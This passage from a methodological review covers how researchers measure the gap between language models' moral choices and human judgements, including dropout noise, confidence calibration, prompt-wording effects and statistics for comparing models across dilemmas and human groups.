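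Each model's distance from the human preference vector was measured on a separate set of 10,000 dilemmas. At a dropout rate of 10%, 24 of the 32 models were closer to people, seven were further away, and one was unchanged.

| Model | Distance without dropout | With 5% dropout | With 10% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.686 | 0.631 | 0.522 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.703 | 0.673 | 0.550 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.808 | 1.663 | 1.300 |
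| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.958 | 0.964 | 1.066 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.170 | 1.262 | 1.291 |

Total entropy and mutual information rose with dropout, while conditional entropy barely changed. Models with larger increases in mutual information tended to become more similar to people in their preferences. Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence can make models' decisions more consistent with human moral intuitions. They acknowledge that dropout made some models less similar to people on particular features, such as age and species, and that it makes individual decisions more variable, which could be a risk when the stakes are high.

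### Why noise can look like agreement

A smaller distance doesn't necessarily mean that a model weighs the moral features more as people do. Suppose a model would spare the younger group in a share p of dilemmas, but noise swaps its answer with probability τ. It then spares the younger group in a share p(1 − τ) + (1 − p)τ, and its AMCE becomes

(1 − 2τ)(2p − 1).

The noise multiplies the original effect, 2p − 1, by 1 − 2τ. If the swap rate is the same for every feature, all nine effects shrink towards zero by the same proportion.

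For example, suppose a model has an effect of 0.9 for number and 0.45 for age, while people have 0.3 for both. If noise swaps one in six of the model's answers, its effects fall to 0.6 and 0.3. The gap between the model and people halves for number and disappears for age, even though the model's priorities haven't changed and it still gives number twice as much weight as age.

This effect could account for many of the improvements. A coin flip's distance from people is about 1.07, and 22 of the 32 models started further away than that. Replacing some of a model's answers with coin flips moves its vector in a straight line towards the coin's, which must bring the model closer to people if the coin is closer to them than the model is. With 10% dropout, 15 of these 22 models moved closer to people.

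However, uniform shrinkage can't explain why six of the 22 models moved further away. Five of these increases were 0.05 or less and may be due to chance, but Llama 3.2 1B's was 0.12. Qwen 3 8B tended to save the smaller group without dropout and shifted towards saving the larger group with it. Uniform noise with a swap rate below one half can weaken a preference but can't reverse it. Dropout may have disrupted a habit, such as picking the same position, that had hidden or distorted the model's response to the groups.

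The unchanged conditional entropy may not rule out shrinkage. Noise that pushed every probability towards one half would raise conditional entropy, but dropout can also lower it, because it changes the network at random each time it runs. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 in every scenario, and dropout changes this at random to 0.9 or 0.1. If the model runs only once on each scenario, conditional entropy falls from 1 to 0.47 and mutual information rises from 0 to 0.53, although the scenario still makes no difference to the answer. Kwon and colleagues don't describe averaging several runs of the same scenario, so part of their increase in mutual information could be noise from dropout.

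Qwen 3 1.7B was also compared with the choices of three human annotators on 100 questions. Dropout reduced the mean squared error from 0.369 to 0.263. This offers little independent support, because even with dropout the model did worse than a constant prediction of one half, which uses no information about the dilemmas and can't have an error above 0.25 when the two choices are coded as 0 and 1.

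A fairer test would compare dropout with deliberate shrinkage. Researchers could multiply a model's original AMCEs by constants between 0 and 1 and find the smallest resulting distance from the human values. Dropout would have to produce a smaller distance than that to show a change in priorities. Researchers could also report the cosine between the model's vector and the human one, because uniform shrinkage doesn't change it. Shrinkage alone could bring Llama 3.1 70B to a distance of 0.550 only if its original cosine was at least about 0.86. That is possible, but the distances alone can't confirm it.

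Noise in the human answers further complicates the comparison. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated eight published political science studies that used the same kind of randomised two-way choices as the Moral Machine. It found that people who saw an identical question twice within moments chose the same option only about 75% of the time.

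If a constant swap rate τ causes these changes, the chance of giving the same answer twice is (1 − τ)² + τ². Setting this to 0.75 gives a τ of about 0.15, which shrinks every effect to about 71% of its true size. If Moral Machine visitors were equally error-prone, their AMCE of 0.49 for age would reflect an underlying effect of about 0.69. A model with the same preferences but fewer errors would then look too decisive, and adding noise would make it look more human. Error rates on the Moral Machine may differ, and Clayton and colleagues note that correcting for error can sometimes weaken an effect or reverse its sign.

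### Asking a model how sure it is

Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that stated confidence and token probabilities are not interchangeable, since either can be calibrated when the other is not.

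On tasks with known answers, a model's stated confidence is often much too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above the confidence implied by token probabilities for the same answers. The largest errors occurred when a model's token probabilities were spread widely but its stated confidence was still high.

A model's stated confidence may be informative even when it is badly scaled. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.16 to 0.27 across four models, and rescaling reduced it to at most 0.032. The rescaled confidence also helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the choice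 of comparison method can change whether stated confidence or token probabilities look better.

Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so researchers can't adjust a model's confidence ratings to match its accuracy. It may also be unclear what the confidence refers to. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) collected 31 answers to variants of a moral dilemma from one small model. All 31 included a confidence rating, even when they recommended no definite choice. Some of the answers without a recommendation described what most people would argue, then said the decision depended on the user's values. A high rating in such an answer could express confidence in the analysis rather than in either action.

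### Giving models a way not to choose

Respondents can show indecision more directly if the experiment offers an option for it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models from 2024 and 2025. It started with 14 forced choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. People chose against the majority in 17.3% of their answers, compared with 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B and 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most varied of the eight models listed in the paper. Much of this difference could reflect disagreement between individuals, as in other comparisons between one model and many people.

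Adding the option to flip a coin avoids that problem, because each person can express their indecision. People used the coin regularly across the scenarios, while models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but much less than people. Replacing the coin with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

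The researchers then trained four open models on 3,960 decisions from 132 people, some of which were coin flips. None of the models had chosen the coin before training, but all did so fairly often afterwards. Qwen 3 14B's accuracy in predicting people's answers rose from 45% to 66%. But more than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and the models did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

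These error rates are hard to judge without knowing how often people flipped the coin. If people flipped it in 30% of cases, a model that flipped at random would make about 70% of its flips in cases where the person had chosen a patient. The models had clearly learned to express indecision, but the figures don't show how much they had learned about when people are undecided.

Models respond quite differently when they can pass the decision to a person instead of flipping a coin. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gave models this option in Moral Machine dilemmas, and they used it in 68% to 100% of cases. A model that avoids flipping a coin to decide who gets a kidney may therefore still hand that decision to a person. The kidney study and this one used different dilemmas, models and instructions, so the type of option may not be the only cause of the difference. A rate near 100% also doesn't show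 which dilemmas the model finds hard, because it hands over the easy ones too.

### Calibration against human splits

When there are no correct answers, researchers can compare the probability a model gives each action with the share of people who choose it. If 70% of people choose an action, a model calibrated in this sense gives it a probability of 0.7.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asked 45 models to predict the distribution of human answers in 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine. Models with instruction tuning, which is training to follow requests, stated a percentage for each option. These percentages were more accurate than the same models' token probabilities. For models without instruction tuning, the paper used token probabilities.

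Their score compares each prediction with an even split over the options:

Score = 100 × (1 − T_model / T_even),

where T_model is the total variation distance between the prediction and the human answers, and T_even is the distance between an even split and the human answers. If people divide 80 to 20 and a model predicts 70 to 30, the distances are 0.1 and 0.3 and the score is 67. A prediction of 100 to 0 would score only 33, although it identifies the majority correctly. When people are themselves evenly divided, T_even is zero and the score is undefined, so the researchers replace it with the average for the whole dataset.

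The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 averaged over the benchmark's two parts, which cover much more than moral questions. This score means it closed about 41% of the distance between an even split and the human answers. Ten models scored below zero, so they were less accurate than if they had predicted an even split every time. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed but made them worse where people were divided. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to tuned models following the task better, and the decline to their concentrating probability on fewer answers.

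A looser standard requires only that models be more uncertain on the questions where people are more uncertain. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this standard by correlating model and human uncertainty, using data that include 2,998 survey questions. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), a broader comparison, found correlations that were generally positive but weak to moderate, and that varied with the task and model. Even a perfect correlation would not imply calibration. If human answers to three questions have entropies of 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and a model's have entropies of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1, the correlation is 1 but the model is far too certain on all three.

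Correcting this kind of overconfidence may require little new learning. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studied systems that rate the severity of cyberbullying in online comments, a task on which annotators often disagree. A system trained only on the majority's labels had an average total variation distance of 0.318 from the annotators' answers. Training on the full distribution of answers reduced this to 0.228. Adjusting the majority-trained system's outputs with 12 parameters reduced it to 0.233, about 94% of the same improvement. Moral dilemmas could be different, but the result shows that a model can move much closer to the split in human answers mainly by becoming less certain.

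The split in people's answers is also an imperfect target for a model's confidence. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found questions on which participants split between the two ends of a rating scale, often while highly confident in their own judgements. A model that matched such a split would be much less certain than most participants. To tell whether a model is as undecided as a typical person, researchers need each participant's confidence or repeated answers, as well as the overall split.

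## How much do the results depend on wording, context and sample size?

The measured deviation depends on which dilemmas a researcher chooses, how they are worded and how many times each is repeated. Reordering the options or adding a remark about the weather should not affect a moral choice, but replacing a stranger with the respondent's own child may reasonably change it. If a model's answer depends on who is in danger, the researcher needs to know whether people's answers change too, and by how much.

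### Labels, order and formatting

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated the Llama 2 part of Takemoto's first Moral Machine study and obtained almost the same nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs). Oh and Demberg then changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and nearly every preference reversed. With the new labels, the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

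A model that always chooses "(B)" should have AMCEs of zero. Llama 2's were not zero because Takemoto's program had not balanced the two options. "Case 1" spared the larger group in 75% of the number dilemmas but the humans in only about 25% of the species dilemmas. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have an AMCE of 0.50 for number, the same as the human value, and −0.51 for species. This flaw probably had less effect on Takemoto's published result for Llama 2, because with the original labels the model chose "Case 1" in 53% of its valid answers. A lean of that size across all dilemmas would add only about 0.03 to the AMCE for number.

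Oh and Demberg balanced the options and tested four open models with 16 versions of the prompt. The table shows how often a model's answer differed from its answer to the original prompt.

| Model | Letters instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | Cases in the opposite order | Double bars between sections | Same answer to all 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 52% | 25% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 78% | 12% | 0.01% |
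| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 43% | 28% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 19% | 11% | 12.6% |

Mistral changed 78% of its answers, whereas a coin flip would change half, so it often chose by position or label. The largest model was the most stable, and it held most firmly to sparing more lives and sparing humans over pets. Some of the changes are due to chance, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6 and would not always have given the same answer to an identical prompt. The models could follow the format, since they handled the same variations well when one option killed people and the other killed nobody.

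Dickerson and colleagues swapped the positions of the two patients in their kidney dilemmas and shuffled the order of the questions. Models changed some individual choices, but their priorities among the patients' features stayed much the same. Oh and Demberg's conclusion that earlier findings about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld may therefore be too broad for findings about a model's general priorities.

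van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how often models contradict themselves without any change in the prompt. They gave four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2,939 posts about personal conflicts from a Reddit advice forum. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts. The models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of unedited posts, so these edits had little effect beyond chance. Retelling the story from another point of view or without the forum's jargon altered 24.3%.

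How the question was asked mattered more. Two structured prompts produced the same verdict in only 67.6% of cases when they differed in features such as where the instructions appeared or whether the explanation came first. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a third version with no instructions, all three gave the same verdict in only 35.7% of cases. Part of that drop could come from sorting the free-form advice into five verdicts, since two human annotators agreed on how to sort it only 66.1% of the time.

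Some instructions also change the moral question. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave 12 models the option of a compromise or a reframed solution. All 12 chose these options more often when the prompt mentioned resolving the conflict than when it was neutral. A model can respond to such an instruction without being unreliable, but results from two studies with different instructions can't be compared as if the models had answered the same question.

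### Yes and no in newer models

Newer models still have biases of this sort. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, posed 20 established dilemmas to ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The models ran in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 1.35 million trials.

One test asks both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" about the same action. Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the action when "yes" means support, and p₋ the probability when "no" means support. Then

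stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1,

bias = p₊ − p₋.

Stance and bias both run from −1 to 1. A model that says "no" to both questions has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, which gives a stance of 0 and a bias of −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning came close, with a bias of −0.91. Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, and attributed −0.70 of the bias to the word itself and −0.21 to its position.

GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a bias of only −0.08. When the letters A and B replaced "yes" and "no", however, it leaned by 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whether the question was about approving or opposing. Swapping labels and positions cannot remove this bias, but averaging the approve and oppose questions cancels it.

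Numerical ratings were steadier. Huang asked for ratings in 24 equivalent ways, and each model's stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, far less than the largest yes–no bias. Researchers who must use two-option questions can at least include every combination of order, label and question direction, so that these biases cancel instead of distorting the measured deviation.

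### Irrelevant details

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short stories or pictures to moral questions. One unpleasant story describes a drunk stranger grabbing the reader's sleeve at a train station, and a neutral one describes brushing out an elaborate hairdo. The word "Later" then introduces an unrelated scenario from MoralChoice. The table shows the average probability of the rule-following action in clear scenarios, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

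| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Shaw and colleagues' headline result, a shift of over 30%, comes from Llama, a model with only three billion parameters. GPT-4.1 shifted by about one percentage point. About 20 of Llama's 30 points appeared even with a neutral story, so most of the drop did not depend on the story's mood. The stories average 941 characters, much longer than the scenarios. If that length made a small model lose track of the question, its answers would become more random and its probabilities would move towards one half. Llama's results for ambiguous scenarios fit this explanation, since its probability fell from 56% to between 51% and 52% whatever the story's mood.

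Qwen3 4B's results are better evidence for an effect of mood, because only the unpleasant stories lowered its score. Reasoning before answering reduced the effects in clear scenarios but did not eliminate them. Telling models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably reduce the effects, and it made them larger for some models.

Context and wording can affect people too. Shaw and colleagues cite an experiment in which pleasant smells made shoppers more helpful, and Wasson and colleagues cite studies in which people's moral judgements changed with the order or wording of the scenarios. Researchers would have to add the same stories to a human survey to find out whether models are more distractible than people.

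### Changes that may rightly matter

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* introduces Contextual MoralChoice, which adds morally relevant details to 302 of the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios. In one base scenario, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with "your family". The model chooses between the same two actions in every version. The shift in its choices is the probability that it breaks the moral rule in the new version minus the probability in the base version, averaged over scenarios.

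The researchers tested 22 models with 60 answers per scenario and version. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, they responded most to consequences, then to emotion, then to relationships. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found the opposite order:

| Added detail | Average shift in people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
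| Relationship | 12.2 points | 5 to 19 |
| Emotion | 10.5 points | 4 to 18 |
| Consequences | 8.3 points | 4 to 13 |

All three shifts are clearly above zero, but 20 scenarios are too few to rank them with much confidence. Survey participants were also told to follow their first intuition, which may have favoured emotion and relationships over consequences.

Some scenarios show larger contrasts. When a scenario contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, the added details shifted people's choices a lot but hardly changed the models' choices. In a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people shifted moderately when they learned what harm the ban would prevent, but some models reversed their choice completely.

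The researchers conclude that agreement on the base scenarios does not imply agreement on the shifts. They measure agreement on the base scenarios by classifying each answer distribution as rule-breaking, ambiguous or rule-following, and agreement on the shifts by the rank correlation between human and model shifts. GPT-5.1 matched people on 45% of the base scenarios, but its correlations were all close to zero. OpenHermes, an older seven-billion-parameter model, matched people on only 35% but had correlations of 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotion.

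Base agreement is still a rough guide to a model's average correlation. If we average each model's three correlations from the published results, the averages have a correlation of about 0.6 with base agreement across the 22 models. Any single model can be an exception, partly because 20 scenarios leave a lot of chance error. The rank correlation between two unrelated sets of 20 shifts has a standard deviation of 0.23.

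The study also found that newer models are more decisive about the ambiguous scenarios than the ones Scherrer and colleagues tested in 2023. Of the 22 models, 19 usually favoured the rule-following action, and recent models such as GPT-5.1 gave probabilities near 0 or 1 in most scenarios. In 12 of the 20 survey scenarios, between 30% and 70% of people chose each action, whereas the Claude 4.5 and GPT models had probabilities in that range in at most four.

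The experiment lacks a control that adds irrelevant details to the scenarios. Most models initially favored breaking the rule less than half the time, so if extra text made their answers more random, they would also seem more willing to break it. This can't explain every shift, because the relationship version adds fewer than two words on average and still produced shifts. But to measure sensitivity to moral details, a researcher should add irrelevant details of the same length to other copies of the scenarios and subtract the shift they produce. The settings that Trhlik and colleagues used, such as a news article or a school essay, need the same kind of control because they change both the task and the amount of text.

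### Dilemmas, wordings and repeats

More answers do not always mean less error. Suppose a researcher estimates a model's average choice probability with S dilemmas, W wordings and R repeats of each combination. If every dilemma appears in every wording, the squared standard error is roughly

SE² = σ_S²/S + σ_W²/W + σ_E²/(S × W × R),

where σ_S is the spread between dilemmas, σ_W the spread between wordings and σ_E the randomness of a single answer. The formula ignores the possibility that a wording affects some dilemmas more than others. The table assumes spreads of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.5.

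| Dilemmas | Wordings | Repeats | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 10 | 1,200 | 0.072 |
| 20 | 6 | 1,000 | 120,000 | 0.070 |
| 200 | 6 | 10 | 12,000 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.055 |

Repeating each dilemma a hundred times as often hardly helps, because the result still depends on the same 20 dilemmas. Huang notes that the 1.35 million answers in his own experiment do not enlarge his sample, because each comparison has at most 18 dilemmas.

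A bootstrap interval takes this into account. The researcher randomly draws as many dilemmas as the study contains, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the answers to each dilemma drawn. The researcher then recalculates the result and repeats the procedure, for example 10,000 times, as the Contextual MoralChoice study does. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these results. Resampling individual answers instead would treat ten repeats of one dilemma as ten dilemmas, making the interval much too narrow.

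Wordings can be resampled in the same way if the conclusion is meant to cover untested wordings. With only six, the interval is crude, so it helps to report the result for each wording as well. The spread between wordings also includes chance error, which Huang estimates from repeats and subtracts. Human answers aren't all independent, because the same person answers several dilemmas. Contextual MoralChoice accounts for this with a regression that gives each person and each scenario its own starting level. The standard deviation of these levels was 0.55 between people and 1.25 between scenarios, so the choice of scenarios mattered more than the choice of people within this sample.

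### Intervals for ranks

A ranking needs intervals too, which the researcher can get by ranking the values again after each bootstrap draw and recording each value's place. Suppose a model chooses honesty in 60% of the dilemmas that test it, care in 58% and loyalty in 40%, each with an independent standard error of 3 points. The difference between honesty and care has a standard error of 3 × √2 = 4.2 points, so care ranks above honesty in about a third of the draws. Both have a rank interval of 1 to 2, while loyalty is almost always third. If people rank care above honesty, the model's ranking is not evidence that it disagrees with them.

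When several values are nearly tied, bootstrap rank intervals can be too narrow. A more cautious method is to calculate an interval for the difference between each pair of values, adjusted for the number of comparisons. A value's best possible rank is one more than the number of values clearly above it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of values minus the number clearly below it.

### Why noise inflates distance

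Chance error inflates the distance between preference vectors, as it does small distributional gaps. Let dᵢ be the true difference between a model and people on feature i, and let eᵢ be the error in its estimate. If the error averages zero and has variance sᵢ², then

E[(dᵢ + eᵢ)²] = dᵢ² + 2dᵢE[eᵢ] + E[eᵢ²] = dᵢ² + sᵢ².

The middle term disappears because the average error is zero. Adding up all the features gives

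E[measured D²] = true D² + Σ sᵢ².

If the errors in the model's effect and the human effect are independent, the error variance of their difference, sᵢ², is the sum of their error variances. With nine effects, each with a combined standard error of 0.1, these errors raise the expected squared distance between the model and humans by 9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

| True distance | Square root of the expected squared distance |
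|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 1.07 | 1.11 |

A model with exactly the same preferences as people would therefore appear to be about 0.3 away from them. The inflation is smaller at the distances found by Takemoto and by Kim and colleagues, who also used large samples. An AMCE has a standard error of 2√[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the share of choices for one side and n is the number of dilemmas. With an even split and 100 dilemmas per feature, the standard error is 0.1. With 10,000 dilemmas in total, each character feature has about 1,670, and sampling error in the model's effects adds only about 0.005 to the squared distance.

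Adding more dilemmas does not reduce the effect of using a single wording. If the choice of wording typically moves each AMCE by 0.1, a study that uses only one wording has an expected inflation of 0.09.

Estimation error should not be confused with randomness in a model's answers, which, as with dropout, can bring a decisive model closer to people.

The simplest correction is to estimate the error variances and subtract their sum from the measured D². The result can be negative when the true distance is small, and the researcher can then report that the distance is indistinguishable from zero. The correction also makes comparisons between models fairer. Without it, if two models are both 0.5 from people, but one has combined standard errors of 0.1 and the other has almost none, their measured distances will be about 0.58 and 0.50.

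### Deciding whether two models differ

A study comparing two models should give both the same dilemmas, because some of the error is then common to both and cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Suppose each model's deviation has a standard error of 0.05. The standard error of the difference is 0.071 if the errors are independent, but only 0.022 if they have a correlation of 0.9. A difference of 0.06 could easily be due to chance in the first case but would be fairly convincing in the second, even though the two models' separate confidence intervals overlap in both.

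1. Before collecting answers, choose the reference group, the dilemmas, the measure of deviation and the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
2. Give both models every dilemma in several wordings and both orders, balance the labels, and repeat each version. Record refusals separately.
3. Calculate each model's squared distance from people, subtract the error variances, and take the difference between the two models.
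4. Resample the dilemmas, the wordings and the people, using the same draws for both models, and recalculate the difference each time. The standard deviation of these differences is the standard error.
5. Form a 95% interval by going 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference from step 3.
6. Conclude that the models differ if the interval excludes zero and the difference has the same sign in most wordings. If the whole interval is smaller than the difference that would matter, treat the models as equivalent in practice. Otherwise, the question remains open.

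Step 5 uses the spread of the resampled differences, not their average, because resampling adds a second round of error that inflates the distances again. A study that compares many models also needs wider intervals. Ten models form 45 pairs, and even if no models differed, about two pairs would be expected to appear different at the 95% confidence level by chance.

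## Which people is the model compared with, and how stable are their judgements?

Even a narrow interval describes a model's distance from only one reference group. Suppose a model has AMCEs of 0.5 for sparing the young and 0.1 for sparing women. It is 0.1 away from a group with AMCEs of 0.5 and 0.2, but 0.5 away from a group with AMCEs of 0.1 and 0.4. By the triangle inequality, these two distances can't differ by more than the distance between the groups, which is about 0.45 here, so the choice of group can matter more when the groups are further apart.

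### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues compared the preference vectors of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status are much weaker in the Eastern cluster of countries and much stronger in the Southern cluster. The Southern cluster also has a stronger preference than the other two for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people crossing legally are about the same in all three. Language doesn't explain the clusters, because they also appear among visitors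 who looked only at the pictures.

Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and visitors from countries with more income inequality treated people of high and low status more unequally. A worldwide average that counts each visitor equally gives more weight to countries with more visitors. The largest national sample has 448,125 respondents and the smallest has 101, so the first country has over 4,000 times as much influence on the average as the second.

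### The same dilemmas in many languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, 2024) put Moral Machine dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them with Google Translate, and posed each one with its two options in both orders. To reduce refusals, they started each model's answer with a sentence ending in "it should save". The models, which include GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, are now at least two years old.

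Their misalignment score is the Euclidean distance between the model and people on the six character features, computed from the shares of dilemmas in which each side is spared. It ranges from 0 to √6 (about 2.45) and is half the distance between the corresponding AMCEs.

Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, averaged below 0.6. GPT-4o mini did worst, mainly because it took the same side almost every time. Judging by the worldwide AMCEs, a coin flip would score about 0.50, and a model that always took the side people usually favour would score about 0.81. So most of the 19 models were probably further from people than a coin flip would be.

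The first column of scores below is for Llama 3.1 70B, the model closest to people overall. The second comes from *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 open models, some released in 2026, on dilemmas that people had judged in their own language. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1.

| Language | Misalignment (Jin and colleagues; lower is closer) | F1 (Farid and colleagues; higher is closer) |
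|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Hindi | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Arabic | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| English | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The two studies disagree about which languages bring models closer to people. They put seven of the ten pairs of languages in opposite orders.

In both studies, the prompt language and the human group change together. The Spanish score from Jin and colleagues could be high because Llama answers differently in Spanish or because Spanish speakers have different preferences. Many Spanish speakers live in Latin America, where several preferences are strong, and a group with strong preferences is further from random answers. A researcher could separate the two causes by comparing the answers in every language with every human group, and by reporting how far random answers are from each group.

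Jin and colleagues found no general disadvantage for languages with fewer speakers. Luxembourgish, for instance, scored 0.37. But a language's number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text in that language a model has learned from. Hindi, one of the world's most widely spoken languages, has the lowest F1 in the later study.

That Hindi result may reflect models repeating one verdict whatever the dilemma, rather than a moral disagreement. On a two-option test with equally common answers, a model that always gives the same verdict has an F1 of 0.33, while a coin flip has an F1 of about 0.5. Translation doesn't explain the gap, since the Hindi dilemmas and judgements were collected in Hindi. Farid and colleagues also examined how one model, Qwen3.5-27B, explained its verdicts. It relied mostly on utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their consequences, in every language except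 Hindi, where reasoning from duties was more common.

### When people can choose equal treatment

People's answers also depend on which options they are offered. Bigman and Gray asked 2,352 adults in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. About half had to choose whether the car should save men or women, and 87.7% chose women. The others could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did.

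In the Moral Machine, visitors spared women in about 55% of the gender dilemmas. The 87.7% is much higher, probably because the question mentioned only gender, so even a slight leaning could decide the answer. On the website, a visitor with the same leaning might care more about who was jaywalking.

Adding the option of equal treatment can greatly change a model's deviation. A model that always saves women differs by about 12 percentage points from people who were forced to choose. If it still chooses women when equal treatment is available, the total variation distance is at least 98 points.

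Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the wording made equal treatment more attractive, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third, equal treatment, didn't. In a second study, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option so that the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half the questions, though large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status.

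The reply also presents unpublished data from the Moral Machine website. After finishing their dilemmas, 585,531 visitors used sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the middle position treating both sides equally. Most favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally, as they had in the dilemmas. For gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and staying on course, the most common choice was equality, which fits the small AMCEs for these features. The slider and dilemma results clearly conflicted only for social status, where visitors favoured people of higher status in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider.

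Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's own preference, which may have pulled the results towards the dilemma answers. But the pattern was similar among visitors who had moved the relevant slider.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equal treatment" doesn't specify what a car should do. They gave 102 people a third option with a definite rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. The table shows how many people chose the third option under each wording.

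| Third option | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a definite impartial rule | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Most people reject decisions based on gender under all three wordings, so a human AMCE for gender mostly reflects how they choose when forced to. For age, the majority view changes with the wording. The samples also differ, and the last one is small. Researchers can still avoid much of the problem by giving people and models the same third option in the same words.

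### Asking the same people again

People sometimes change their answers even when the options stay the same. Boerstler and colleagues gave participants the same six kidney-allocation dilemmas in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, 47 of the 52 participants changed at least one answer. Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in the dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time in the three that divided them.

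Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason participants changed their answers. In one of the divisive dilemmas, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They could also correct a choice before confirming it, but did so in fewer than 2% of trials. Boerstler and colleagues cite similar results for trolley-style dilemmas, where Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found in 2023 that 8% to 20% of participants switched between approving and rejecting the sacrifice.

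The larger study by Keswani and colleagues found that people also change how they weigh the patients' features. Some participants relied increasingly on the one feature they considered most important, while others kept shifting weight between several. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a few people changed their minds while explaining their reasons about whether a patient's dependents should matter.

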